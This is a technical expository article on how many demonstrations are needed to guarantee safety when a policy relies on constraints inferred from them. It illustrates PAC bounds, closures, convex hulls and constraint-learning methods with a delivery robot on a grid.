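# How many demonstrations make a policy built on inferred constraints provably safe?

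## What it means to guarantee safety under inferred constraints

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In most practical settings the agent must also respect limits, which engineers often cannot write down in full. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of cars merging on a highway, where the acceptable gap shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Engineers can often get recordings of people who respect the limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning aims to recover the limits from these recordings, so that an agent can plan within them on a task that nobody demonstrated.

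The inferred constraints may be wrong, so theorists study how much data is needed to make the resulting policy safe, with what probability and under which assumptions. The published results are hard to compare because they differ in the kind of data counted and the kind of safety guaranteed.

A small example helps to distinguish these. A delivery robot works on a floor divided into a ten-by-ten grid of square cells. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Its depot is the bottom-left corner. A stairwell fills the nine cells where columns 4 to 6 meet rows 4 to 6, and the robot must never enter it. The sixth cell of the left-hand column is a crossing where people walk, which the robot may use only occasionally. The robot has recordings of safe routes but not the rules themselves, and it must plan a new safe route.

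### Constrained decision problems

The usual model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, build it from a set of states (here the 100 cells), a set of actions (the four moves), the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ (here 0.9), a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with a threshold ξ. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To be feasible, it must satisfy, for every cost function c,

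J(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ ξ

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all the runs that the policy can produce. Discounting makes late costs count for less. On the grid, a cost of 1 incurred after five moves contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the weights of all steps together add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

This cumulative constraint limits the expected cost, so single runs may exceed the threshold. Suppose the robot flips a coin at the depot. On heads it follows the bottom row and then the right-hand column to the top-right corner. On tails it goes up the left-hand column and along the top row, reaching the crossing after five moves. If each step on the crossing costs 1, a tails run costs 0.59 and a heads run costs nothing, so the expected cost is 0.295. The policy is feasible under a threshold of 0.3, although every tails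 run costs almost twice that.

The stairwell needs a hard constraint, which no step of any trajectory may violate. Liu and colleagues get it from the same formula by lowering the threshold to the smallest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, so that low-cost trajectories can no longer offset a high-cost one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes another encoding, in which any violation incurs a heavy penalty and sends the agent to a failure state it can never leave. Learning is much harder under hard constraints because the policy has to satisfy them at every step, regardless of random outcomes.

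The theory often summarizes a policy by its occupancy measure μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. On the grid, this is a table of 400 numbers, one for each pair of cell and move, that add up to 10. For the coin-flipping robot, the entry for moving up on the crossing is 0.295. The expected cost J(π) is the sum of every entry multiplied by its cost, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. One method relies on this linearity when it plans inside a hull of demonstrated policies. Liu and colleagues multiply the measure by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1. On the grid, this divides each entry by 10, and a threshold has to be divided by 10 too.

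Feature expectations are a shorter summary. The designer picks d features to measure at every step, such as "on the stairs" and "on the crossing", and records the expected discounted total of each. The coin-flipping policy has the feature expectations (0, 0.295). Lindner and colleagues assume that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features. In a finite problem, some list of features always satisfies this assumption, because the 400 occupancy entries can themselves serve as features. With a short list the assumption is restrictive, because no inferred constraint can capture a hazard that none of the features measure.

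### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the robot has a single recording, of the heads route along the bottom and up the right-hand side. The route takes 18 moves, visits 19 cells and gives no evidence of the stairwell. Every route between those two corners that only goes right and up takes 18 moves, so a demonstrator who didn't know about the stairs might have chosen the same one. In general, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Many methods reduce this ambiguity by assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward, so that a detour is evidence of an obstacle, but this route has no detour.

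The robot can still act safely. It can take the 19 visited cells as its learned safe set and never leave them, and provided its wheels do not slip it will never fall down the stairs. One demonstration is enough for this conservative policy to be safe. It is also close to useless. Let the next address be the fifth cell of the left-hand column, four moves from the depot, with a single reward of 1 on arrival. The best safe policy earns 0.9³, about 0.73, and the cautious robot earns nothing. The difference is what Lindner and colleagues call policy regret:

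regret = (best return in the true safe set) − (best return in the learned safe set)

The cautious robot treats 72 of the 91 safe cells outside the stairwell as unsafe. These mistakes reduce its reward, but treating an unsafe cell as safe can destroy the robot. A reckless planner that treats all 100 cells as safe makes only nine mistakes, all of the dangerous kind, so a plain count of mistakes would rank it above the cautious planner.

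Some methods deliberately accept a little risk. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) look for a policy that balances conservatism against following high-reward trajectories with potentially unsafe steps. Other work keeps the learned safe set inside the true one and studies how fast the learned set grows. A bound can cover safety, usefulness or both, and needing few demonstrations is much less impressive when the bound covers only safety.

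### Probably approximately correct

Most of the guarantees take a form that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 for learning yes-or-no rules. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out as follows. An unknown rule f, from a class of rules that the learner knows, labels every object x. The learner receives examples that nature draws independently from an unknown distribution D, each with its correct label, and outputs a hypothesis h. The learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples, h disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of new objects from D:

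P( Pr[ h(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over a new object and the outer one is over the data. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to achieve this for given ε and δ. Servedio explains that both tolerances are necessary. Without ε the learner might have to see every rare case, and without δ it would have to succeed even when the data are unrepresentative.

For safety the formula has a weakness. If D picks each of the 100 cells with equal probability, the reckless planner has an error of 0.09 and passes any test with ε = 0.09, stairs and all. A safety guarantee has to bound the dangerous error by itself:

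P( Pr[ h calls x safe, but x is unsafe ] ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

When the learner outputs a policy and the constraint is cumulative, the corresponding safety guarantee is that J(π) ≤ ξ + ε holds for every cost function, with probability at least 1 − δ. For usefulness, the guarantee in Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, is that the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Under inferred constraints, the comparison is with the best policy in the true safe set.

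The distribution D matters as much as the two tolerances, since the guarantee covers only objects drawn in the same way as the examples. Servedio gives the analogy of an animal that learned which plants to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The robot faces a similar change when it moves to the left-hand column. Its one recording puts all the weight on 19 other cells, and a hypothesis can be correct on all of those and wrong everywhere else. Coverage is how much of the relevant space the data reach. Steier notes that a learner that explores can create its own coverage, whereas one with a fixed dataset is limited to what the recordings cover.

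### What the bounds count

A sample complexity has a unit, and papers on inferred constraints use at least five.

- Demonstrated policies. One policy is one way of behaving, such as the coin-flipping rule above.
- Trajectories per policy. A single run of the coin-flipping policy shows a crossing total of 0 or 0.59, never the true 0.295, so a learner that needs feature expectations must average over many runs. Twenty policies with fifty runs each make 1,000 recordings, and a bound of "twenty demonstrations" may refer only to the first number.
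- Tasks. Each new address is a new reward function over the same floor, with the same stairwell. Demonstrators who all go to one corner leave most of the floor unvisited, however many of them there are.
- Labels. A supervisor answers "safe" or "unsafe" about a cell or a route. Unlike a recording of safe behaviour, a label can mark the stairwell directly.
- The learner's own steps in the environment. A robot that explores pays in moves, some of which may be dangerous.

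Safety guarantees also differ in when they begin to apply. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish algorithms that are safe only after they converge from those that are also safe during training. A learner that trains on a fixed set of recordings takes no risk during training because it does not act. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count the learner's own episodes and require the expected cost to stay under the threshold in every episode. They must assume that prior knowledge already certifies at least one safe policy, because the learner has no experience of its own to make the first episode safe.

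### Which safety the guarantee promises

The strictest guarantee covers every trajectory, so the robot never enters the stairwell. A slightly looser one allows a small probability p that the robot enters it at some point during a run. A third limits only the expected cost, as in the CMDP formula.

The last two are related but not interchangeable, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that connects them. Every run that enters an unsafe state contributes at least one visit, so the probability of ever entering is at most the expected number of visits. Keeping expected visits below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of an accident below 0.01. But a low accident probability does not guarantee an equally low expected number of visits. A robot that strays into a danger zone on one run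 in a hundred, and then stays for 20 steps, has an accident probability of 0.01 and an expected count of 0.2. If visits are discounted, a low expected cost no longer guarantees a low accident probability either. A robot that is certain to enter the stairwell for one step after 18 moves has an expected discounted cost of only 0.9¹⁸, about 0.15.

The probability p is also distinct from δ. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 of every 100 datasets, on average, lead to a policy that enters the stairwell on at most one run in a hundred. This limit does not apply to the rest, and the robot's owner cannot tell from the guarantee which kind of dataset they have.

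A guarantee that averages over tasks is weaker still. Suppose the robot serves 20 addresses and travels safely to 19 of them, but its route to the twentieth always leads through the stairwell. Its average accident probability is 0.05, so it satisfies a guarantee that the average stays below 0.1, even though every trip to the twentieth address results in an accident.

### Covering a space and measuring a class of rules

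The amount of data that suffices depends on how large the space is and how complicated the constraint may be. An ε-net accounts for the size of the space. It is a set of points such that every point in a region lies within distance ε of at least one of them. If the robot's floor is a continuous square, 10 metres on a side, and distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, the centres of the 100 cells form a net with ε = 0.5 metres. Halving ε to 0.25 metres takes 400 points. With a third coordinate of the same length, such as height for a drone, the two nets need 1,000 and 8,000 points.

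Nets are useful when safety cannot change abruptly over short distances, because checking each net point also covers the points in between. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) draw a ball of radius ε around each state in an expert's safe trajectories, so those states form an ε-net of the union of the balls. Learning theory also uses the term in a sense unrelated to distance. In the textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, an ε-net is a set that contains at least one point from every possible region of error whose probability is at least ε.

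The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the richness of a class of yes-or-no rules. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Half-planes have VC dimension 3.

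Suppose the robot knows that the forbidden cells fill a single upright rectangle. Four cells arranged in a diamond can be labelled in every possible way, because for every subset of them some rectangle contains that subset and excludes the rest. No five cells can, because a rectangle that contains a leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest cell of the five must also contain any that remain. The VC dimension is therefore 4, and it stays 4 on a floor of a million cells. If instead any set of cells might be forbidden, every labelling of the floor is possible, so the VC dimension equals the number of cells, which is 100 on this floor and a million on the larger one. The label on one cell then gives no information about its neighbour, and the robot has to learn the floor cell by cell.

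## The smallest region that contains every safe example

The PAC definition allows both false positives and false negatives, but the paper that most people cite for it, Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), is stricter. It requires a program that "never says yes when it should not", although the program may reject a small fraction of the things it should accept. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out two further differences: Valiant's learner receives only positive examples, and it may ask whether objects it chooses are positive. A robot that has only recordings of safe behaviour also learns from positive examples alone, but it cannot ask such questions.

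### Why the smallest region is safe

Suppose the learner knows a class of possible safe regions, such as all upright rectangles. It discards every region that leaves out one of its examples. The true region survives, because it contains all of them. The learner then keeps only the states that lie in every surviving region. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, write this set, the closure of the sample X, as

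CLOS(X) = the intersection of all regions h in the class with X ⊆ h

The closure contains no unsafe state, because the true region is one of the sets in the intersection and an intersection lies inside each of its members. This holds for any number of examples from any distribution, so this part of the guarantee has no failure probability δ. A learner that must avoid every unsafe state also cannot use a larger region, because any state outside the closure is missing from at least one region consistent with the examples, and that region might be the true one.

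The smallest region is guaranteed to be safe only if the class it is chosen from contains the true safe region. On the robot's floor, the true safe region is not a rectangle, because it has a hole where the stairwell is. The smallest rectangle around the 19 cells of the recorded route is the whole floor, including the stairwell.

A class is closed under intersection if the overlap of any two of its regions also belongs to the class. Rectangles have this property. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) lists other such classes, including linear subspaces and intersections of half-spaces. In such a class, the closure is the smallest region in the class that contains every example.

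Without this property there may be no smallest member, and a learner that has to choose one can make a serious error. Suppose the robot is correctly told that the safe region is the whole floor minus one rectangle of unknown size and position. Demonstrators drive the full length of columns 3 and 7 and of rows 3 and 7, which covers 36 cells. The 64 unvisited cells form nine separate blocks. The four largest have nine cells each, and one of those is the stairwell. A learner that must return the smallest region of this form containing every visited cell has four candidates, each with 91 cells. Three of them include the entire stairwell. Choosing at random does not help much, because every candidate leaves out at most nine of the 64 unvisited cells, so at least one particular unvisited cell has a probability of at least 55/64, or 86%, of being included.

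Ben-David and colleagues worked out when a learner that must choose a region from its class can succeed. The class needs a finite VC dimension. For any small η, there must also be a list of surviving regions in which each state outside the closure appears in at most a fraction η of the regions. The length of the list must not depend on the sample. The learner picks a region from the list at random. Even then, the guarantee is only that the total error is small, so the chosen region may include some unsafe states.

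A planner doesn't need this restriction, since it can work inside a closure of any shape. But the closure may be tiny. In the stairwell example, any unvisited cell might be a one-cell stairwell, so the closure is exactly the 36 visited cells and the robot has learned nothing beyond its recordings. As Hanneke and colleagues explain, results by Natarajan from 1987 and Shvaytser from 1990 show that learning without unsafe mistakes depends on the VC dimension of all the intersections. The class of single forbidden rectangles has VC dimension 4, but removing one rectangle after another can produce any set of cells, so the dimension of the intersections is 100.

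Half-planes can't be learned from safe examples alone, for the same reason. Their intersections include polygons with any number of corners, and the VC dimension of these polygons is infinite, so no fixed number of safe examples is enough to learn which side of a straight line is dangerous. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), this remains impossible even if safe states make up a substantial share of all states that occur. Hanneke and colleagues prove that half-spaces become learnable once the learner can ask for labels.

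More specific knowledge also helps. If the robot knows that the stairwell measures three cells by three, it can rule out the two-cell-wide strips along the left and bottom walls. The closure then grows from 36 to 64 cells, leaving only the four blocks of nine in doubt.

### How many examples a box takes

Safety doesn't depend on the number of examples in this setting, so the sample complexity measures usefulness. It is the number of examples the learner needs before it wrongly excludes at most a fraction ε of the safe states, weighted by how often demonstrators visit them. For boxes, a short proof gives this number.

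Suppose the true region is a box in d dimensions, with a lower and an upper limit on each of d quantities such as speed, tilt and load. The learned box spans the smallest to the largest value seen of each quantity. Along each of the true box's 2d faces lies a slice of the box just thick enough to have probability ε/(2d). If at least one example falls in each slice, the learned box reaches into all of them, so whatever it misses lies inside the slices, whose total probability is at most ε.

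A single example misses a given slice with probability 1 − ε/(2d), so N independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε/(2d))ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Nε/(2d)). There are 2d slices, so the probability that some slice stays empty is at most 2d·e^(−Nε/(2d)). Setting this to at most δ gives

N ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

With ε = δ = 0.05, two dimensions require 80 × ln 80, or 351 examples, and ten dimensions require 400 × ln 400, or about 2,400. In two dimensions, increasing confidence by reducing δ tenfold adds only 184 examples, whereas halving ε doubles the requirement to about 700.

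The logarithm of the dimension is an artifact of the proof. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) shows that for every intersection-closed class, the closure needs a number of examples of order (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε, which is optimal up to a constant factor. An earlier bound by Auer and Ortner had an extra logarithm of the VC dimension. The class of boxes in d dimensions has VC dimension 2d. The improved bound has no small explicit constant, so the older formula is still more convenient for calculating actual numbers.

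Valiant's own example was a rule made of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins at most k yes-or-no conditions or their negations with "or", as in "the gate is closed or the conveyor is off". The learner starts with every possible clause, so it accepts nothing at first, and deletes each clause that a safe example violates. No safe example can violate a clause of the true rule, so those clauses stay and the learner never accepts an unsafe situation. If M clauses are possible and ε = δ, Valiant showed that (2/ε)(M + ln(1/ε)) examples are enough. As long as the learned rule is too strict by more than ε, each new example has a more than ε chance of removing at least one clause, and there are only M clauses to remove.

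With ten conditions and at the 5% level, k = 2 gives 200 clauses and a bound of about 8,100 examples, while k = 3 gives 1,160 clauses and a bound of about 46,500.

### When any set of cells might be safe

If the robot knows nothing about the shape of the safe region, that region could be any set of cells. The class of all such sets is closed under intersection, and the closure of the examples is the set of visited cells. The robot misses the safe cells that no example has visited, and their total probability is the unseen probability mass.

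A cell with probability p stays unseen after N independent examples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so it adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected unseen mass. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, note that this expression is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is below 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up S cells gives

expected unseen mass ≤ S/(eN)

Bringing this down to 5% takes about 740 examples on a floor with 100 cells and about 74,000 on a floor with 10,000 cells. A box takes 351 examples on either floor.

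The bound is close to the truth in the worst case, which Berend and Kontorovich also identify, where one cell is common and the many others are equally rare. If a depot accounts for 87% of the examples and each of 99 other cells for 1 in 741, the cells still unseen after 740 examples have an expected total probability of 4.9%. If all 100 cells were equally likely, 299 examples would be enough to bring that figure below 5%.

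These figures are averages over datasets. A PAC guarantee also needs a margin for unlucky data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen mass exceeds its average by less than 3√S·ln(1/δ)/N, for δ up to 0.1. At δ = 0.05 this raises the requirement to about 2,500 examples for 100 cells and 92,000 for 10,000 cells. The margin is a much smaller share of the requirement on the larger floor.

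The robot's owner can also estimate the unseen mass from the data, using I. J. Good and Alan Turing's method. The owner counts the cells that occur exactly once among the examples and divides by N. If 30 cells occur once in 740 examples, the estimate is 30/740, or about 4%. Its average error is tiny, and the owner doesn't need to know how many cells are safe.

### Convex regions

A designer often knows something about the shape of the safe region without knowing that it is a box. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that if any two combinations of speed and load are safe, everything on the straight line between them is safe too, which makes the region convex. Convex regions are closed under intersection, so the closure of the examples is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. A later method for CMDPs applies the same idea to whole policies.

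The VC dimension of convex regions is infinite. For points on a circle, the hull of any subset excludes all the others, so a demonstrator whose states all lie on a circle never teaches the learner about the next one. Useful bounds therefore need an assumption about the distribution, and the standard one is that the examples are uniform over the true region. Besau, Gusakova and Thäle (2024), in *Random polytopes in convex bodies*, give the two classical rates for the expected share of the volume that the hull misses, for a fixed dimension d and large N:

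- order (ln N)^(d−1)/N for a region with flat sides
- order N^(−2/(d+1)) for a region with a smoothly curved boundary

The hull fills a flat-sided region quickly once there are examples near its corners, but it leaves gaps all along a curved boundary. For a square, a formula in *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (Brunel, 2017) gives a missing share of about (8/3)(ln N)/N after N examples, which is 1.8% after 1,000. For a curved region in d dimensions, halving the missing share takes 2^((d+1)/2) times as many examples, which is 2.8 times as many in two dimensions, 45 in ten and about 1,450 in twenty.

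Products of balls, where each group of variables has its own round limit, fall in between. Besau and colleagues find that the highest-dimensional ball in the product sets the power of N. For a ten-dimensional product of five discs, the missing volume shrinks at order N^(−2/3)(ln N)⁴, much faster than the N^(−2/11) for a ten-dimensional ball. The shrinkage is therefore slow when a curved limit ties many variables together. Missing volumes far above these averages are also rare. *A universal deviation inequality for random polytopes* (2013) bounds the probability that the missing volume is far above its usual order.

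Brunel reports that no estimator can improve on the rate N^(−2/(d+1)) in the worst case. If the true region has at most r corners and the learner knows r, an estimator can achieve an error of order r(ln N)/N by returning the smallest polytope with at most r corners that contains the examples. But such polytopes are not closed under intersection, so the estimate can extend outside the true region. The smaller error is an improvement if both kinds of error count equally, but a robot using this estimate loses the hull's guarantee that every point inside it is safe.

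The rates above hold the dimension d fixed, and in high dimensions they are useful only for enormous samples. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) summarizes how many uniformly drawn examples the hull needs to fill most of the region as d grows. For a cube, the threshold is near 2.14ᵈ examples. With noticeably fewer, the fraction of the cube inside the hull tends to zero, and with noticeably more, the hull fills nearly all of the cube. For a ball, the threshold is near d^(d/2).

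| Dimensions | Learner knows the region is a box (ε = δ = 0.05) | Hull of a cube, 2.14ᵈ | Hull of a ball, d^(d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 5,300 | 4 million | 10 trillion |

The thresholds are only order-of-magnitude estimates, so the comparison means little at ten dimensions. At twenty, a learner that knows the region is a box needs hundreds of times fewer examples than one that doesn't, even if the true region is the same cube in both columns and the data are the same.

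### From a safe region to a safe policy

The closure contains no unsafe state, wherever the examples come from, so a change of distribution cannot make the learned safe set unsafe. But the set can be useless for a new task, because it leaves out 5% of what the demonstrators do, and the new task may lie entirely within that part.

The bounds also assume independent examples, but successive cells on one route are not independent, so it is safer to count each whole run as one example. Suppose the robot wants only to copy a demonstrator on the same task, and the demonstrator always makes the same move in the same cell. The robot then behaves exactly like the demonstrator until it reaches a cell that no recording contains. If a run of the demonstrator passes through a given cell with probability q, the chance that N recorded runs miss the cell and the next run enters it is q(1 − q)ᴺ, which is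 below 1/(eN) as before. Summing over the S cells, the chance that the robot reaches any unseen cell during a run is at most S/(eN), averaged over datasets. With 100 cells, 740 recorded runs bring this bound down to 5% and about 3,700 bring it to 1%, however long the runs are and even if the wheels sometimes slip.

Rajaraman and colleagues study a harder version, in which the expert may make different moves in the same state at different times. They measure how much reward the learner loses over an episode of H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert wherever possible, goes wrong at each step with a probability of order S/N. One mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, so the total loss is of order SH²/N.

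They also prove that no method avoids this in general. Their worst case has one common state and many rare ones, each with probability 1/(N + 1), much like the worst case for unseen mass. The expert's move leads to a new random state, and any other move leads to a dead end without reward. The dead end can stand for the stairwell. In a rare state it has never seen, a learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it gets no reward for the rest of the episode. Letting the learner question the expert during N episodes does not help, because a learner that departs from the expert's advice enters the dead end and learns nothing more.

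Knowing the environment's transition probabilities does help. The bounds for a deterministic expert, up to constant factors, are as follows.

| What the learner has | Loss that a known method achieves | Loss proved unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| N recorded runs | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| N episodes with an expert to question | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| N recorded runs and exact transition probabilities | the smaller of SH^(3/2)/N and H√(S/N) | SH/N |

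For the robot's 100 cells and 18 moves, SH² is 32,400 and SH is 1,800. If the expert's choices are random, the first two achievable losses grow by a factor of ln N.

The square of H, which matters most for long tasks, comes partly from the expert whose habits change at every step and partly from counting every step after an accident. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss for much more general classes of policies. It finds that the number of demonstrations need not grow with the horizon when the total reward of an episode is bounded and the class of policies is simple enough. The total stays bounded if an accident is counted once, regardless of how many steps follow it.

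None of this covers a new goal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) warn in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that an expert's policy can fail when it is transferred to an environment with different dynamics or additional constraints. The recordings also determine that policy only in the states the expert visits. A planner with a new goal will make moves in familiar cells that nobody has made there before, so it has to know where those moves can lead.

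For a hard constraint, the planner needs a list of the possible successor states of every move it might use, but not their probabilities. It can then prune the learned safe set by removing each cell where every move might lead outside the set, and repeating this until nothing changes. From any remaining cell, the robot can stay inside the set forever. If the wheels never slip, pruning keeps all 36 cells of columns 3 and 7 and rows 3 and 7. If they can slip one cell sideways, even too rarely to appear in any recording, pruning removes all 36, because lanes one cell wide leave no room for a slip.

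If nobody can supply the list, the robot has to sample. If a move stays in the set in all n observations, its probability of leaving is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. The total risk of an 18-move route stays below 1% if each move's risk is below 1 in 1,800. Establishing this for all 18 moves at once with 95% confidence takes about 10,600 observations of each move. If the designer knows that the wheels slip equally often everywhere, the robot can pool its observations and needs only about 5,400 in total.

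## Robot motion planning with states proved safe or unsafe

The closure uses only the fact that demonstrators stayed safe. A robot that also knows what cost they were trying to minimise, such as path length, can learn from their detours. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), the learner knows this cost, how the system moves, which controls it allows, and where each task starts and ends. Any trajectory that fits the known dynamics, controls and endpoints but has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration must break the unknown constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

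### What a detour reveals

(3, 5) means the cell in column 3 and row 5 of the robot's floor. A demonstrator who wants to make as few moves as possible travels from (3, 5) to (7, 5), on the other side of the stairwell. The straight route takes four moves, but the demonstrator goes down to row 3, across and back up, which takes eight. At least one of (4, 5), (5, 5) and (6, 5) must therefore be unsafe. A route along row 4 would take only six moves, so at least one of (4, 4), (5, 4) and (6, 4) must be unsafe too.

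An integer program combines such clues. It gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and imposes two kinds of condition:

- for each demonstration, the sum of O(z) over its cells is 0
- for each cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over its cells is at least 1

Each solution is a possible unsafe set that fits the data. To test a cell, the robot sets the cell's variable to 0 and runs the solver again. If there is no solution, every set that fits the data contains the cell, so the cell is unsafe.

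A cell z passes this test only if some lower-cost trajectory passes through z and otherwise contains only cells known to be safe. If every lower-cost trajectory through z also contains another unvisited cell, then z and all visited cells could be safe and every other cell unsafe. This assignment fits the data because each lower-cost trajectory still contains an unsafe cell, so the robot cannot prove that z is unsafe.

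On this floor, no number of demonstrations can prove any particular stairwell cell unsafe, because a route that touches one stairwell cell and otherwise stays safe is never shorter than the best safe route. Such a route either enters and leaves the cell through the same neighbour, which wastes two moves, or cuts through a corner. Cutting from (3, 4) through (4, 4) to (4, 3), for example, takes as many moves as the safe route through (3, 3).

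Diagonal moves of length √2 would change this. The shortest route from (3, 5) to (5, 3) would then run through (4, 4) and have length 2.83, while the shortest safe route has length 3.41. Since (4, 4) is the only cell between the endpoints on the only shorter route, one demonstration of three moves proves it unsafe. The other three corners can be proved unsafe in the same way. The remaining five cells stay unproved, because a route that enters the middle cell of a side is never shorter than one that goes past it, and the centre has no safe neighbours.

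Chou and colleagues ran a similar example on a five-by-five grid with diagonal moves and a U-shaped unsafe region. At the start, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe data alone | Sets that also explain the cheaper trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells are still unvisited. Six are provably unsafe, and at least one of the other two must be unsafe. No further demonstration can determine which, because every lower-cost trajectory that passes through one of these two cells also passes through another unsafe cell.

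### Which states a robot can prove unsafe

When a robot's positions are continuous, infinitely many trajectories score better than the demonstration on the task objective, so the method samples them. Hit-and-run sampling starts from the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of whole trajectories, moves a random distance that keeps the trajectory feasible and better-scoring, and repeats. The method can also vary only a short stretch of the demonstration. If a sampled trajectory differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be unsafe. Unlucky sampling can produce fewer proofs, but those it produces are still valid.

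The main theorem limits what any amount of data can prove. If the system moves at most a distance Δx per time step, every state that the robot can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the boundary of the unsafe set. This is because all other states on the trajectory used in the proof are safe, so the boundary is at most one step away. On the robot's floor, this outer shell consists of eight stairwell cells and excludes the centre. Shorter time steps make the shell thinner, and in continuous time only the boundary remains.

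The provable part may be much smaller than the shell. If the dynamics permit only one path from start to goal, there is no alternative to compare the demonstration with. Straight demonstrations also reveal nothing under a path-length cost, because no other route is shorter.

### From unsafe states to safe ones

On a grid without further assumptions, proving one cell unsafe never shows that another is safe. A cautious planner can still use only the visited cells, as in the previous section. This changes if the robot knows the general shape of the constraint. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, describe the unsafe set by a known formula with unknown parameters θ, such as the sides of a box. If F is the set of all parameters that fit the data, then

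proved safe = the states that are safe under every θ in F

proved unsafe = the states that are unsafe under every θ in F

Suppose the delivery robot, again limited to four directions, knows that the hazard is one rectangle. Demonstrators have driven the full length of columns 3 and 7 and of rows 3 and 7. Safe data alone left all 64 unvisited cells in doubt. Adding the eight-move detour from (3, 5) to (7, 5) shows that the rectangle contains a cell of row 5 between the two columns. The rectangle cannot cross a visited lane, so it lies in the central block of nine cells. The other 55 unvisited cells are therefore safe, and together with the 36 visited cells they make up the entire true safe set.

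The same detour shows that the rectangle reaches rows 4 and 6, since six-move routes along those rows would have been shorter. A second detour, from (5, 3) to (5, 7), shows the same for columns 4 and 6. The robot has now proved all nine stairwell cells unsafe, whereas the grid version could not prove any. The same number of demonstrations would be enough on a floor of a million cells, provided the lanes ran right beside the stairwell.

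By a counterpart of the shell theorem, the robot can prove a state unsafe only if that conclusion would follow from the formula, the demonstrations and the knowledge that the whole shell is unsafe. The centre of the stairwell meets this condition.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) compared the two representations on a U-shaped obstacle in continuous space. The parametric version, which described the obstacle as three boxes, recovered it exactly from six demonstrations. Even with eleven demonstrations, the grid version could not prove that the regions along the long straight edges were unsafe.

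Another test used a simulated quadrotor with a twelve-dimensional state. The unknown constraint was a box that limited three angular velocities. Two demonstrations of 25 time steps each were enough to recover the full volume of the safe box, with no errors among either the safe or the unsafe states. Sampling took eight and a half minutes, and solving the program took twelve seconds.

This is far fewer than the 575 independent examples that the formula for boxes requires in three dimensions at the 5% level. When the safe set is itself a box, the smallest box around the demonstrated states fits the data whenever any box does. The proved-safe set is therefore this smallest box, the closure, with or without the lower-cost trajectories, so the two flights must have reached all six limits between them. Demonstrators who minimise a cost often go right up to the limits, and the experimenters also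 chose informative demonstrations. When they drew 35 pairs of start and goal at random for the U-shaped obstacle, the method still learned the constraint, but it needed more demonstrations because many of them never came near the obstacle.

### Guarantees without a failure probability

As with the closure, none of these proofs involves a δ, because the true constraint satisfies every condition in the program. Anything all solutions agree on must therefore be true of it. If the dynamics are deterministic and modeled exactly, a planner that uses only states proved safe obeys the hard constraint at every time step.

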